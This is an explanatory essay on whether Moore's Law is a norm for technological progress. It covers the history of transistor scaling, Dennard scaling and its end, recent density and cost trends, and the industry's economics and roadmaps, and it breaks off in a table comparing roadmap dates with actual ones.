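# Whether Moore's Law Is a Norm for Technological Progress, Including Progress in AI

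## What Moore's Law says and what it would mean for it to be the norm

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on an economical computer chip doubles at a steady interval. Gordon Moore, who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, put the interval at one year in 1965 and at two years in 1975. Most components are transistors, the small switches a chip uses to compute and store data. Intel's *Press Kit* defines the law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost". The law describes what one industry managed to make and sell over about half a century, and is not a law of physics.

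Cheap computing changed so much else in those decades that people came to treat progress in chips as a guide to technology in general, and to expect similar improvement in cars, medicine, energy and now artificial intelligence. Whether they should expect this depends first on the definition of Moore's Law, which has changed more than once.

### Two papers, ten years apart

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) describes how the cost per component of an integrated circuit depends on the number of components it contains. An integrated circuit puts many components on one piece of silicon, and in 1965 it had to compete with circuits that workers wired together from separate parts. A simple chip cost roughly the same to make however many components it carried, so adding components lowered the cost of each one. Past a certain point, the cost per component rose because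 defects ruined a larger share of the more crowded chips. Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip in 1965. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much.

He tracked this cheapest count, not the largest number of components a factory could fit on a chip. His evidence for the yearly doubling was thin. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, the lithography specialist Chris Mack describes a plot of five points, from Fairchild's first planar transistor in 1959 to a chip of roughly 64 components, which was still in development (Mollick 2006). Growth from one component in 1959 to 64 in 1965 is six doublings in six years. Ten more yearly doublings give 2 to the power of 16, or 65,536, which is the basis for Moore's forecast of 65,000 components by 1975. He thought the industry could get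 there through engineering alone, without any fundamental research.

Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, divided the trend into its causes. By his account, the number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips explained a factor of 20, and finer lines, which let engineers place components closer together, explained a factor of 32. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the surface on isolation and wiring.

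Intel was preparing a new type of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, whose layout left almost no space unused, and Moore thought clever design could provide at most another factor of four. His revised forecast follows almost directly from the arithmetic. The number of components on a chip had doubled about 16 times in 16 years, with larger chips accounting for 4.3 doublings, finer lines for 5 and clever design for 6.6. Without clever design, there would have been 9.3 doublings, or one every 21 months. Moore wrote that the new slope "might approximate a doubling every two years" by the end of the decade.

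Moore predicted the rate correctly, but partly for the wrong reason. Charge-coupled memories proved too sensitive to natural background radiation and failed commercially, so the slowdown he expected over five years came almost at once, as Mollick recounts. In the 1975 paper, Moore also switched, without saying so, from counting components on the cheapest chips, as he had in 1965, to counting them on the most complex ones.

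### Doubling times and yearly rates

Change is exponential when a quantity grows or shrinks by the same percentage in every unit of time. A quantity that starts at N₀ and doubles every T years reaches N₀ × 2^(t/T) after t years. On an ordinary graph, its curve stays low at first and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by a fixed factor, the same growth is a straight line and a slowdown appears as a bend. This is why Moore and nearly everyone after him used logarithmic scales.

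The annual improvement rate is 2^(1/T) − 1. A doubling every 24 months is 41% a year, not 50%, because each year's gain builds on the last. A doubling every 18 months is 59% a year. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil, in IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse*, equates 18 months with 46% a year. Both figures are correct, because Smil's is the continuously compounded rate, ln 2 divided by T, which is lower but produces the same growth. The two rates are almost equal for slow technologies but differ more for fast ones, so a comparison that mixes them understates the lead of chips.

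| Doubling time | Gain per year | Continuous rate | Gain in 10 years | Gain in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100% | 69% | 1,024-fold | 1.1 quadrillion-fold |
| 18 months | 59% | 46% | 102-fold | 11 billion-fold |
| 24 months | 41% | 35% | 32-fold | 34 million-fold |
| 36 months | 26% | 23% | 10-fold | 100,000-fold |
| 23 years | 3% | 3% | 1.3-fold | 4.4-fold |

Growth in components per dollar has to be converted before it can be compared with a fall in cost. If a dollar buys 41% more components each year, the cost of one component falls by 29% a year, since 1 divided by 1.41 is 0.71. A 41% annual fall in cost is much faster.

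The 18-month figure came from David House, an Intel colleague of Moore's, who combined the two-year doubling of components with rising clock speeds to estimate how fast a processor's performance would grow. "I never said 18 months," Moore later protested, but the figure spread anyway, usually as the doubling time for transistor counts. Over a decade, doubling every 18 months produces about a hundredfold gain, compared with a 32-fold gain from doubling every 24 months.

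### Form, speed and duration

Calling Moore's Law the norm for technology can be a claim about form (technologies generally improve by a steady percentage, whatever it is), speed (they double about every two years) or duration (they keep improving steadily for five decades). A technology that improves by 3% a year for fifty years matches Moore's Law in form and duration, and ends up 4.4 times better. One that doubles every two years for six years and then stalls matches its speed, and ends up eight times better. One that matches all three, doubling every two years for fifty years, ends up tens of millions of times better.

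Much of the disagreement in the literature comes from people defending or attacking different parts of this bundle. Ray Kurzweil (2001) makes the broadest claim in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, that technology in general improves exponentially. In his entry in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he explains that this happens because each generation of tools helps to build the next. Researchers who work with the Generalized Moore's Law keep the exponential form but let the speed vary. For example, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, describe costs that fall exponentially at a rate particular to each technology. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) cites work by Christopher Magee and colleagues in which performance improves by between 3.1% and 65% a year, which means doubling times from 23 years down to 17 months.

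Smil accepts that other technologies improve steadily but objects that they do so more slowly, mostly at 1.5 to 3% a year. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the economist William Nordhaus, casts doubt on the norm even within computing, because it finds a major break in the trend around the Second World War. His earlier working paper, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), estimates perhaps a tenfold gain in the whole century before the war, then growth of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. The prewar gain works out to a little over 2% a year, which is within Smil's range for other technologies, so computing began to improve unusually fast only around the time of the war.

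### Whether chips themselves kept to the law

All of these positions assume that chips followed Moore's Law. Ilkka Tuomi denied this in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* in 2002. He wrote that the law "never was valid" and tested each of its popular versions against published data.

His main evidence is the transistor count of Intel's processors. It doubled about every 22 months in the first decade after 1971, though irregularly. The interval was closer to 33 months after the 80386 family arrived in the mid-1980s, and about 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. The 18-month version of the law fits these counts badly. Intel's first processor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and doubling every 18 months would have given about 1.5 billion by 2000, but the Pentium 4 had 42 million.

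The two-year version fits the same data far better. It predicts 52 million transistors for 2000, and the two endpoints imply an average doubling time of 24.5 months. The average is this close to Moore's figure, despite the long later intervals, in large part because the contents of the chip changed. In the late 1990s Intel began to put large blocks of fast memory on the processor chip itself, and memory cells pack more densely than processing circuits. One Celeron processor went from 7.5 million transistors to 19 million within a few months of 1998 because Intel added memory to it.

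Tuomi also rejected the economic version, in which the price of computing halves every 18 months, but he miscalculated the halving times. He relied on estimates by Ernst Berndt and colleagues that desktop computer prices, adjusted for quality, fell by 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, 34% a year from 1989 to 1994 and 41% a year from 1994 to 1999. Tuomi converted these rates into halving times of about 50, 28 and 24 months, which are the times something growing at those rates would take to double. Prices falling at those rates halve in about 42, 20 and 16 months. The popular version was therefore much too fast for the 1980s and slightly too slow for the late 1990s. Tuomi's complaint about irregularity still stands. So does his warning about measurement, because he also cites an estimate by Ariel Pakes of only 17% a year for 1995 to 2000, which means a halving time of 45 months for nearly the same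 machines and years.

Kurzweil replied in 2003 that a dispute over the length of the doubling time doesn't change the fact that growth is exponential, and that what matters is how much computation a dollar buys, which also increases with faster clocks and better designs. His second argument is good, and the corrected price figures support it. His first concedes more than it seems to, because exponential growth requires a constant doubling time. If the doubling time lengthens from 22 months to 33 and then to 54, the line on a logarithmic plot bends. Kurzweil's case is stronger over thirty years than over any ten years within that period.

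Some of the smoothness in the famous graphs also came from the choice of data. Mollick noticed that Moore's 1975 plot has no chips between 1965 and 1968. Moore explained in 1979 that he had left out the chips of those years because few came near the complexity that factories could have achieved. This was reasonable for charting the frontier, but Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, had already reprinted the graph in *Science* and *Scientific American* in 1977. The reprints appeared without Moore's label limiting the graph to complex circuits, and readers took it for the history of chips in general. The date assigned to a chip is also a choice. A 16-kilobit memory chip belongs in 1976 if dated by first availability and in 1983 if dated by peak sales.

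A later study, *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021), avoids several of these problems by taking the densest product of each year and separating transistor density from chip area, which Moore's count combines. It used Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013. Transistors per chip doubled every 14 months at first and every 25 months later, close to Moore's figures. Transistors per square millimetre doubled every 17 months and then every 33. The count grew faster than density because chips were also getting bigger, with their area doubling every 8.3 years. In the later period, density contributed 0.36 doublings a year and area 0.12, which together doubled the count every 25 months. Density rose in six waves, separated by flat stretches of at least three years.

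| Quantity | Period | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1959–2013 | 14, then 25 months | Burg and Ausubel |
| Transistors per mm² | 1959–2013 | 17, then 33 months | Burg and Ausubel |
| Transistors per Intel processor | 1971 to late 1990s | 22, then 33, then 54 months | Tuomi |
| Transistors per mm², memory chips | late 1970s to mid-1990s | 26 months | Mollick |
| Computer power | 1940–2001 | 19 months (from 55% a year) | Nordhaus |

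Tuomi's criticism still leaves rapid growth, roughly exponential over several decades, at a rate that depends on the quantity plotted. The choice of quantity matters when comparing other technologies, because most of them have no components to count. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) restates the law as an exponential fall in the cost per transistor, a form that can also be applied to electricity or steel. Other technologies have no single rate to match, since density has improved by about 29% a year since the early 1970s, the transistor count by about 39%, and computer power by 55% since 1940. Even the lowest of these rates is roughly ten times the top of Smil's usual range.

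## Why smaller transistors were better in almost every way, and when that stopped

Chips improved faster than most other products mainly because manufacturers kept making transistors smaller. In most engineering, improving one quality makes another worse, as when a faster car burns more fuel. But for about thirty years, each smaller transistor was cheaper than the one before it, switched faster and used less power. Most of the improvement in speed and power use ended in the mid-2000s. Transistor density is still rising, though slowly, and it is no longer clear that newer transistors cost less.

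### How printing makes components cheap

Manufacturers print chips by lithography. They coat a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, with a light-sensitive film. A machine shines light through or off a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the circuit, and projects a reduced image onto the film. A chemical bath dissolves the film wherever the light fell, which leaves parts of the wafer bare. The manufacturer can then etch the bare areas, deposit a new material on them or implant atoms that change how they conduct, before removing the rest of the film. Manufacturers repeat this process dozens of times, aligning each layer precisely with the earlier ones, to build the transistors and then the wires above them. The finished wafer holds many copies of the circuit, which a saw separates into chips.

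Light exposes every component in the pattern at once, so a crowded pattern takes no longer to print than a sparse one. This is why the cost per chip in Moore's 1965 argument was nearly fixed. The cost of a component is therefore

cost per component = cost of the wafer ÷ (components on the wafer × share that work)

Halving a component's area halves its cost if the other two terms stay the same. This requires reducing its length and width to 71% of what they were, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about a half. In *The End of Moore's Law* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks asks why the industry didn't shrink components to a quarter or a sixteenth in one step. His answer is the yield, the share of components that work. Smaller features leave less room for error in aligning one layer over another. They also need purer materials, because a few stray atoms matter more in a smaller component.

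Printing on a flat surface also makes each improvement in precision count twice, once for length and once for width. Brooks calculates that after 25 doublings, a chip of the same area holds 33.5 million times as many components, while the equipment has to work on a scale only 5,793 times finer. To double density every two years, equipment makers had to improve precision by only 19% a year, which raised density by 41% a year. But 19% is still well above the 1.5 to 3% a year that Smil considers usual for other technologies, so geometry explains only part of the chip industry's lead over them.

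### Dennard scaling

Cheaper components would have been much less useful if they had overheated the chip. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed how to avoid this. Their rule, now known as Dennard scaling, is to divide all of a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor k. The electric field inside the transistor, which is voltage divided by distance, then stays the same, so the small transistor works like the large one.

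Each transistor's area falls by a factor of k², so k² times as many fit on the chip. The current falls by k. The capacitance, the charge a transistor needs per volt, also falls by k, because it is proportional to area, which falls by k², divided by the thickness of an insulating layer, which falls by k. The time a transistor takes to switch is the charge it has to move (capacitance times voltage) divided by the current, so it falls by k too. Its power is voltage times current, which falls by k². Since there are k² times as many transistors, each using 1/k² as much power, the power per unit of area doesn't change.

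| Quantity | Change | With k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width and thickness | divided by k | 0.71 |
| Voltage and current | divided by k | 0.71 |
| Transistors per unit of area | multiplied by k² | 1.96 |
| Switching delay | divided by k | 0.71 |
| Energy per switch | divided by k³ | 0.36 |
| Power per transistor | divided by k² | 0.51 |
| Power per unit of area | unchanged | 1 |

In practice k was usually about 1.4 from one generation of chips to the next, according to *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a report by the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body. A new chip of the same size, at about the same cost, had twice as many transistors, and each could switch 1.4 times as often. The chip could therefore do about 2.7 times as much switching per second without producing more heat.

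The rule became useful for processors only after a change in circuit design. In older circuits, a logic gate (a small group of transistors that computes one simple function) drew power even while holding a value. This was becoming a problem by the early 1980s, when one Hewlett-Packard processor dissipated over 7 watts, a very large amount at the time. By the middle of the decade, most processor makers had adopted a design called CMOS, in which a gate draws significant power only while it is switching, about 1% of the time. The National Research Council estimates that the change cut the power used by a computation more than 30-fold.

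Real chips still got hotter, for two main reasons. Supply voltages stayed at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s, although Dennard's rule called for lower ones. Designers also raised clock speeds faster than transistors were speeding up, by dividing the work into shorter steps. A clock cycle lasted 60 to 90 basic gate delays at the end of the 1980s, but only 12 to 25 by 2003–2004. With improvements in the transistors factored out, Intel's Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as its i486 of 1989 but used 23 times as much power. Part of the growth in processor speed therefore came from letting chips use more power, which couldn't continue because air cooling can't remove more than about 130 watts from a chip.

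### Why a bit can shrink and an airliner cannot

A smaller component is an improvement only if it still does its job, and a transistor's job is unusually easy to do on a small scale. Brooks compares a digital signal to a pile of sand on a table. If you only need to know whether there is a pile, half as much sand gives the same answer, and so does half of that. Similarly, a circuit element only needs to detect whether the previous one sent a yes or a no, so designers can keep reducing the current and voltage as long as the two values remain easy to tell apart. Brooks notes that Moore made an exception for energy storage in 1965, because storing a given amount of energy takes a certain number of atoms.

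Most products, like energy storage and unlike bits, have to handle a physical quantity. An airliner has to lift people of a certain weight, a field has to produce calories and a power plant has to deliver electricity. A half-size version of any of them does roughly half as much. Engineers can reduce waste, but only up to a limit. An engine that already turns 40% of the energy in its fuel into motion can become at most 2.5 times as efficient. A transistor, by contrast, can now represent the same yes or no in roughly a millionth of the silicon it needed in the early 1970s.

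This explains well why chips could improve for so long, but less well why they improved so quickly, since the digital abstraction would have held just as well if each doubling had taken ten years. The explanation also doesn't rule out fast progress in other technologies, because a factory can learn to make the same solar panel for less money without shrinking it.

Computer memory did not keep shrinking as long as processors did, although it should have, because it stores only bits. A computer's main memory, DRAM, stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. Manufacturers can still make the cells smaller, but etching the tall, narrow capacitors has become so expensive that a smaller cell costs no less. *The Future of Memory* (2025) describes the cost per byte as flat for over a decade. Moore's exception applies to DRAM because each cell is in effect a very small energy store.

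SRAM, the fast memory inside processors, has become hard to shrink for a different reason. Each cell stores a bit in a pair of inverters, simple gates that hold each other's output steady, and these work reliably only if their transistors closely match. As transistors approach atomic dimensions, small manufacturing differences make them harder to match. Logic circuits don't have this problem because every stage restores the signal to full strength before passing it on. *Towards Memory Specialization* (2025) finds that SRAM cells have hardly shrunk since the 7-nanometre generation of chips, which entered production in 2018. On-chip memory helped Intel's transistor counts keep up with Moore's Law in the late 1990s, but it now limits gains in transistor density.

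These cases narrow Brooks's argument. A technology can shrink for a long time if it handles information and can correct small errors as it operates, and logic circuits do both unusually well.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

Even in logic circuits, the threshold voltage could not keep shrinking. This voltage is the height of the energy barrier that holds back electrons when a transistor is off. Because electrons vary in energy, a few always get over the barrier and leak through. The number rises exponentially as the barrier gets lower, by about tenfold for every 100 millivolts according to the National Research Council.

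This didn't matter at first. Thresholds were once around 800 millivolts, and so little current leaked that engineers could keep lowering the threshold for years, as Dennard's rule required. But a cut from 800 to 400 millivolts multiplies the leakage by about 10,000. At the 130-nanometre generation, leakage began to limit how far engineers could lower the voltage, and by the 90-nanometre generation, around 2004, it was adding noticeably to the chip's power consumption. Engineers then almost stopped lowering the threshold. They also had to keep the supply voltage up, because a transistor slows down when its supply voltage is too close to its threshold.

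Better lithography couldn't solve the problem, because the spread in the electrons' energy depends on temperature, not transistor size. At room temperature the spread corresponds to about 26 millivolts. Cooling the chip would reduce it, but refrigeration usually costs more than it saves, except perhaps in large computing centres. Heat blurred the difference between on and off long before each pile of sand was down to a single grain, which is when Brooks expected the shrinking to end.

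With the voltage fixed, shrinking a transistor saves much less energy. The energy needed to switch it is proportional to its capacitance times the square of the voltage. When both shrank, this energy fell by a factor of k³, but now it falls only by a factor of k. Suppose designers again use k = 1.4, put twice as many transistors on a chip and run them 1.4 times as fast. The new chip uses twice as much power as the old one, which was already close to the limit for air cooling. To keep power the same, designers could fill only half the chip. They would then have as many transistors as before, running 1.4 times as fast, so the chip would do 1.4 times the work of the old one instead of the 2.7 times that Dennard scaling would have given.

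### What happened to computer speed

Clock speeds stopped rising first. They rose from about 25 megahertz in 1985 to 3 gigahertz in 2002. At that pace they would have reached about 270 gigahertz by 2018, but a fast desktop processor that year ran at about 4 gigahertz.

Transistors were still getting smaller, so designers used the extra ones to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. This was more efficient than building one larger processor. Doubling the transistors in one processor made it only about 50% faster (Intel's engineers called this Pollack's rule), while two cores could in principle do twice the work. But to use multiple cores, programmers have to divide a program into parts that can run at the same time, and many programs don't divide well. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, 64 cores make the program less than nine times faster, and no number of cores can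 make it more than ten times faster.

John Hennessy and David Patterson, who wrote the standard textbook on computer architecture, charted the slowdown using SPECint, a set of test programs that do mostly whole-number calculations. The National Research Council relied on an earlier edition of their book to describe the same trend, in which processor performance grew by more than 50% a year for 16 years before growth slowed sharply.

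| Period | Performance gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 20 months |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 40 months |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 6 years |
| 2015–2018 | under 4% | about 18 years or more |

At these rates, processors became about nine times faster between 2003 and 2018. If they had kept getting 52% faster each year, they would have become more than 500 times faster.

*Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026), a reanalysis of SPECint results on the blog The Shape of Code, finds a milder slowdown. It uses machines that ran more than one version of the test to model how scores convert between versions, then fits a trend to each version. Average performance rose by about 26% a year in the 1990s, 14% on the versions introduced in 2000 and around 2007, and 10.5% on the version introduced in 2017. The slowdown is probably milder partly because the newer analysis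 follows the average desktop computer, while Hennessy and Patterson follow the leading processors. Converting scores between versions could also introduce errors. The blog dates the break to about 2007 and attributes it to the end of Dennard scaling, but its own growth rate had already nearly halved with the version from 2000. Both sets of figures show a large slowdown, but they differ on whether the recent rate is nearer 4% a year, which doubles performance in 18 years, or 10%, which doubles it in seven.

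The slowdown made specialised chips more attractive. These perform fewer kinds of calculation than an ordinary processor but need less time and energy for each. A graphics processor, or GPU, runs at about a third of the clock speed of an ordinary processor but does around a hundred times as many calculations per cycle. Earlier attempts to depart from the standard design had mostly failed. Brooks cites the Lisp Machine, the Connection Machine and Japan's fifth-generation computer project, all of which conventional computers soon overtook. An ordinary processor that improves by 52% a year makes up a tenfold disadvantage in five and a half years, but one that improves by 4% a year takes almost 60 years. GPUs were the main exception even before the slowdown, because video games needed more speed than ordinary processors could provide, and they later became the main hardware for AI.

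### Density and cost in 2026

Moore's Law concerns the number of components, not their speed, so it could in principle have survived all of this. The best place to check whether it did is the Taiwanese company TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer of chips. TSMC gives its chip generations names such as N3 and N2, for 3 and 2 nanometres. These names once referred to the size of a feature on the chip but are now only labels.

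| Generation | Compared with | Density gain | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | N16 | 3-fold (logic) | 2018 |
| N3E | N5 | about 1.6-fold (logic) | 2023 |
| N2 | N3E | 1.15-fold (mixed), up to 1.2-fold (logic) | late 2025 |
| A14 | N2 | more than 1.2-fold (logic) | planned for 2028 |
| A13 | A14 | about 1.06-fold | planned for 2029 |

The threefold gain TSMC gives for N7 is over N16, two generations earlier, so each generation gained about 1.7-fold on average. The latest gain was much smaller. According to Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, N2 entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025 with 15% more transistors per unit of area than N3E for designs that mix logic, memory and analogue circuits, and up to 20% more for logic alone. The lower figure for mixed designs is consistent with SRAM cells barely shrinking any more.

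The next steps are also small. TSMC expects A14 to raise logic density by more than 20%, and TSMC (2026) announced an area saving of 6% for A13. Together they would raise density by roughly 28% between late 2025 and 2029, or about 6 to 7% a year. At that rate, density would take ten years or more to double. Burg and Ausubel found that it doubled every 33 months in the decades up to 2013. The plans may also slip. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that another generation, A16, has moved to 2027, and that TSMC has no plans through 2029 to use High-NA lithography machines, the newest kind, which can print finer lines. If TSMC can keep to its schedule without them, precision alone is probably not what limits density now.

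It is harder to establish whether transistors are still getting cheaper, because manufacturers don't publish their prices. Zvi Or-Bach, who runs the chip company MonolithIC 3D, argued in 2014 that the cost per transistor had stopped falling at the 28-nanometre generation. He later cited Milind Shah of Google, who told a conference in 2023 that the cost had stayed flat since that generation. Or-Bach has an interest in this conclusion because his company promotes stacked chips as an alternative to shrinking transistors, but Shah's agreement gives it more weight.

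Whether N2 lowers the cost per transistor depends on the price of a wafer. If the share of working chips stays the same, the cost falls only when density rises by more than the price. A widely repeated rumour put an N2 wafer at $30,000. In *IEDM 2025*, an analysis for the research firm TechInsights, Jones (2025) pointed out that this would be more than 1.5 times the price of a 3-nanometre wafer for 1.15 times the density, making each transistor at least 30% more expensive. Jones doubted the rumour and expected most customers to pay less. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) relays a report of a 10 to 20% increase, which would put the cost per transistor in a mixed design between 4% lower and 4% higher than before.

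Even the lower estimate is far from the halving that each generation used to bring. Customers do get a better transistor, since N2 uses 25 to 30% less power at the same speed, which may be worth more to them than a lower price. But Moore argued in 1965 that adding components makes each one cheaper, and on these figures that has nearly stopped being true at the leading edge, partly because of higher factory costs.

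Manufacturers can still put more components into a product by using more silicon. TSMC now joins several chips in one package and measures the package's total area in reticles. A reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. TSMC's largest packages in 2026 cover 5.5 reticles, and it plans one of 14 reticles for 2028, with room for about ten large processor chips and 20 stacks of memory. Area would then grow about 2.5-fold in two years, so the number of components per package could grow faster than Moore's Law even if density didn't change. Larger chips contributed to Moore's original trend too, but density was also rising quickly, which made each component cheaper. A package with 2.5 times as much silicon needs 2.5 times as much wafer, which the customer has to pay for.

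## How money, planning and growing research effort kept chips on schedule

Physics allowed transistors to shrink, but each generation cost chip makers more than the last. They could afford it because cheaper components brought in more revenue. From the 1990s they also gave their suppliers a common timetable. They kept adding researchers throughout the whole period.

### How each generation paid for the next

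When the price of a component falls, a chip maker's revenue falls too, unless customers buy enough extra components to make up the difference. If the price drops by 30% a year, they have to buy 43% more each year to keep revenue level. Demand for most products, such as bread, would not grow that much in response to a 30% price cut.

For decades, each fall in the price of chips made it worthwhile to put them into something new, such as calculators, personal computers and phones. Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*, estimate that the cost of components fell by about 30% a year for nearly three decades while chip sales grew by over 15% a year. Together, these rates mean that the number of components sold grew by more than 60% a year. Chip manufacturing also grew much faster than the US economy, rising from 0.04% of GDP in 1958 to 0.26% in 1985 and 0.77% in 1997,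 according to Flamm (2004) in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*.

Much of the money went into new factories. Rock's law, which Moore credited to the Intel board member Arthur Rock, says that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, or rises 19% a year. NamePros' *How to Build a $20 Billion Semiconductor Fab* relays figures from the writer Brian Potter, who puts the cost at $4 million in the early 1970s and up to $25 billion today. That is 12.6 doublings in a little over 50 years, or about one every four years, which matches Rock's law. Chip makers were already complaining about the cost in the 1970s, when a factory approached $10 million. TechInsights' *Design Costs too high?* points out that many types of machine inside a factory now cost more than that.

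Newer factories cost more to build, but each also produced far more. They processed larger wafers and threw away fewer defective chips, and Flamm estimates that the cost per square centimetre of working silicon therefore stayed roughly constant. A new generation of lithography arrived every three years and halved the area of a component, which by itself would cut the cost of a component by 21% a year. Memory designers also packed components more tightly, so a chip with four times as many components was only about 1.4 times as large. Together, these changes would cut the cost of a component by 30% a year, which is close to how fast the prices of memory chips and microprocessors fell between 1974 and 1995. Flamm took the 1.4 figure from memory chips, so the comparison with memory prices is not a fully independent test, although the price data came from a separate source.

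Factory costs still grew faster than sales. Growing at 19% a year, the cost of a factory rises 5.7-fold in a decade, while sales growing at 15% rise only fourfold, so the industry can afford fewer leading factories. Chip companies adapted by splitting design from manufacturing. Conversable Economist (2025), summarising work by Brian Albrecht and colleagues, explains that contract manufacturers such as TSMC pool orders from many designers, which keeps expensive machines busy and spreads the cost of research. TSMC typically spends 30 to 50% of its revenue on factories and equipment, and often more than 40 to 60% once research is included. It has to commit this money years before it knows what demand will be, so cheaper chips made the next factory affordable only if customers bought its output.

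### Growth in chips, computers and users

Customers also had to be able to use the extra components. In 2017 the computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis argued that growth had to be exponential at three levels at once: the chip, the whole computer and the community of users. A lag at any one level would have held back the other two.

They stress that a processor consists of huge numbers of nearly identical parts, and that twice as many parts can carry out twice as many steps of a calculation, which is true of few other products.

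A computer also needs memory, cooling and connections that keep pace with its processor, since a processor does nothing while it waits for data. Engineers had to find and remove new bottlenecks in every generation. Denning and Lewis cite Jonathan Koomey's data, in which computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009. The trend began before the integrated circuit existed, so it can't have depended on Moore's Law alone.

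Programs also had to supply enough work for the added hardware. The sequential part of a program severely limits the gain from extra cores only if the task stays the same size, and users often give a faster machine a larger task. If a tenth of the original task is sequential and doesn't grow, while the rest grows with the number of cores, 64 cores do 0.1 + 0.9 × 64, or about 58 times as much work as one core in the same time. John Gustafson made this argument in the 1980s, and it holds for jobs such as web search, in which many cores can run the same steps on separate pieces of data.

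In Denning and Lewis's simple model of how users adopt a technology, each adopter persuades others at a steady rate, so the number of adopters grows exponentially until few people are left to persuade. Sellers then need another product or another group of buyers. Denning and Lewis infer from Rock's law that the market has to at least double with each generation of chips to pay for the new factory. This overstates the growth needed, because factory costs took four years to double and a generation lasted only two or three. The market had to grow by 41 to 68% per generation.

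Their account explains well why long exponential growth is rare, since a technology that meets one of these conditions usually fails another, but it explains less well why chips doubled every two years rather than every five. Denning and Lewis also concluded that exponential growth would probably continue for decades, although Hennessy and Patterson's figures show that single processors were improving by less than 4% a year by 2017.

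### A timetable for the whole industry

A new generation of chips needs a better lithography machine, along with light-sensitive film, etching tools, cleaning chemicals and inspection equipment that work at the new size. Different companies make these. If a generation depended on 11 technologies, and each had an independent 90% chance of being ready on time, all 11 would be ready only 31% of the time. A supplier that expects the others to be late also has a reason to delay its own work, because otherwise it would pay for development years before anyone could use the result.

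American chip makers began to plan together in 1987, when they were losing ground to Japan. They set up a research consortium called SEMATECH with a budget of $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department. Rivals could cooperate this closely because a 1984 US law gave registered research consortia partial immunity from antitrust law. In 1991 nearly 100 people from industry, universities and government met to work out how to print lines 120 nanometres wide by 2000, about a generation ahead of forecasts. Chip makers generally thought this was possible but doubted it would pay.

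Moore, by then chairman of Intel's board, led the next attempt. In November 1992, about 200 people met for three days in Irving, Texas, and wrote a 15-year plan that they called a roadmap. *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia, 1997) defines a roadmap as a set of shared performance targets, the milestones and technical options for reaching them, and a common path for research. Eleven working groups covered areas such as lithography, wiring and packaging, and debated in joint sessions until their plans were compatible.

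Spencer and Seidel, who both took part, describe a detailed plan. For every third year up to 2007, it listed the line width, the number of bits on a memory chip, the chip area and the cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon. This cost was to fall slowly, from $4.00 to $3.50. The planners allotted 35% of it to lithography, 25% to metal wiring and etching, 20% to cleaning, 15% to furnaces and implants, and 5% to measurement. A company that made lithography machines therefore knew when its next model had to be ready and roughly how much its customers could spend on using it. The planners also concluded that the industry was investing too little in design, testing and packaging compared with manufacturing, and SEMATECH started work on these areas in 1993.

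Almost 300 people attended the workshop for the 1994 roadmap update. Many experts doubted that Moore's Law could last another 15 years, but the planners couldn't agree on how it would slow down, so they assumed that it wouldn't. After the 1997 edition the roadmap became international, with sponsors from the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It ran until 2016, when a broader roadmap for devices and systems replaced it. Flamm (2009) writes in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* that no other global high-technology industry had all its major producers jointly plan the direction and pace of new manufacturing technology.

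### How far the prophecy fulfilled itself

Many people in the industry explain Moore's Law as a self-fulfilling prophecy, which held because chip makers believed it and worked to meet it. In Flamm's careful version, a company that expected its rivals to bring out a new generation in three years had to do the same or lose its customers, even if they would all have earned more at a slower pace.

Moore also promoted the belief on purpose. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) argues that Moore used the law to push his own engineers, sell chips and outcompete other firms. Intel couldn't keep to the law without materials and machines from other companies, so Moore and his closest associates advertised the law throughout the industry and then helped establish the roadmaps.

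The best evidence that a target changed the pace of chip development comes from the 1990s. New generations of chips had been arriving every three years, and in 1992 SEMATECH set out to cut the interval to two. The 1992 and 1994 roadmaps still used three-year steps, but the industry moved faster than they projected.

| Line width | Date in the 1992 roadmap | Actual introduction |
|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | 1998 | 1997 |
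| 180 nm | 2001 | 1999 |
| 120 nm (130 nm in practice) | 2004 | 2001 |
| 100 nm (90 nm in practice) | 2007 | about 2004 |

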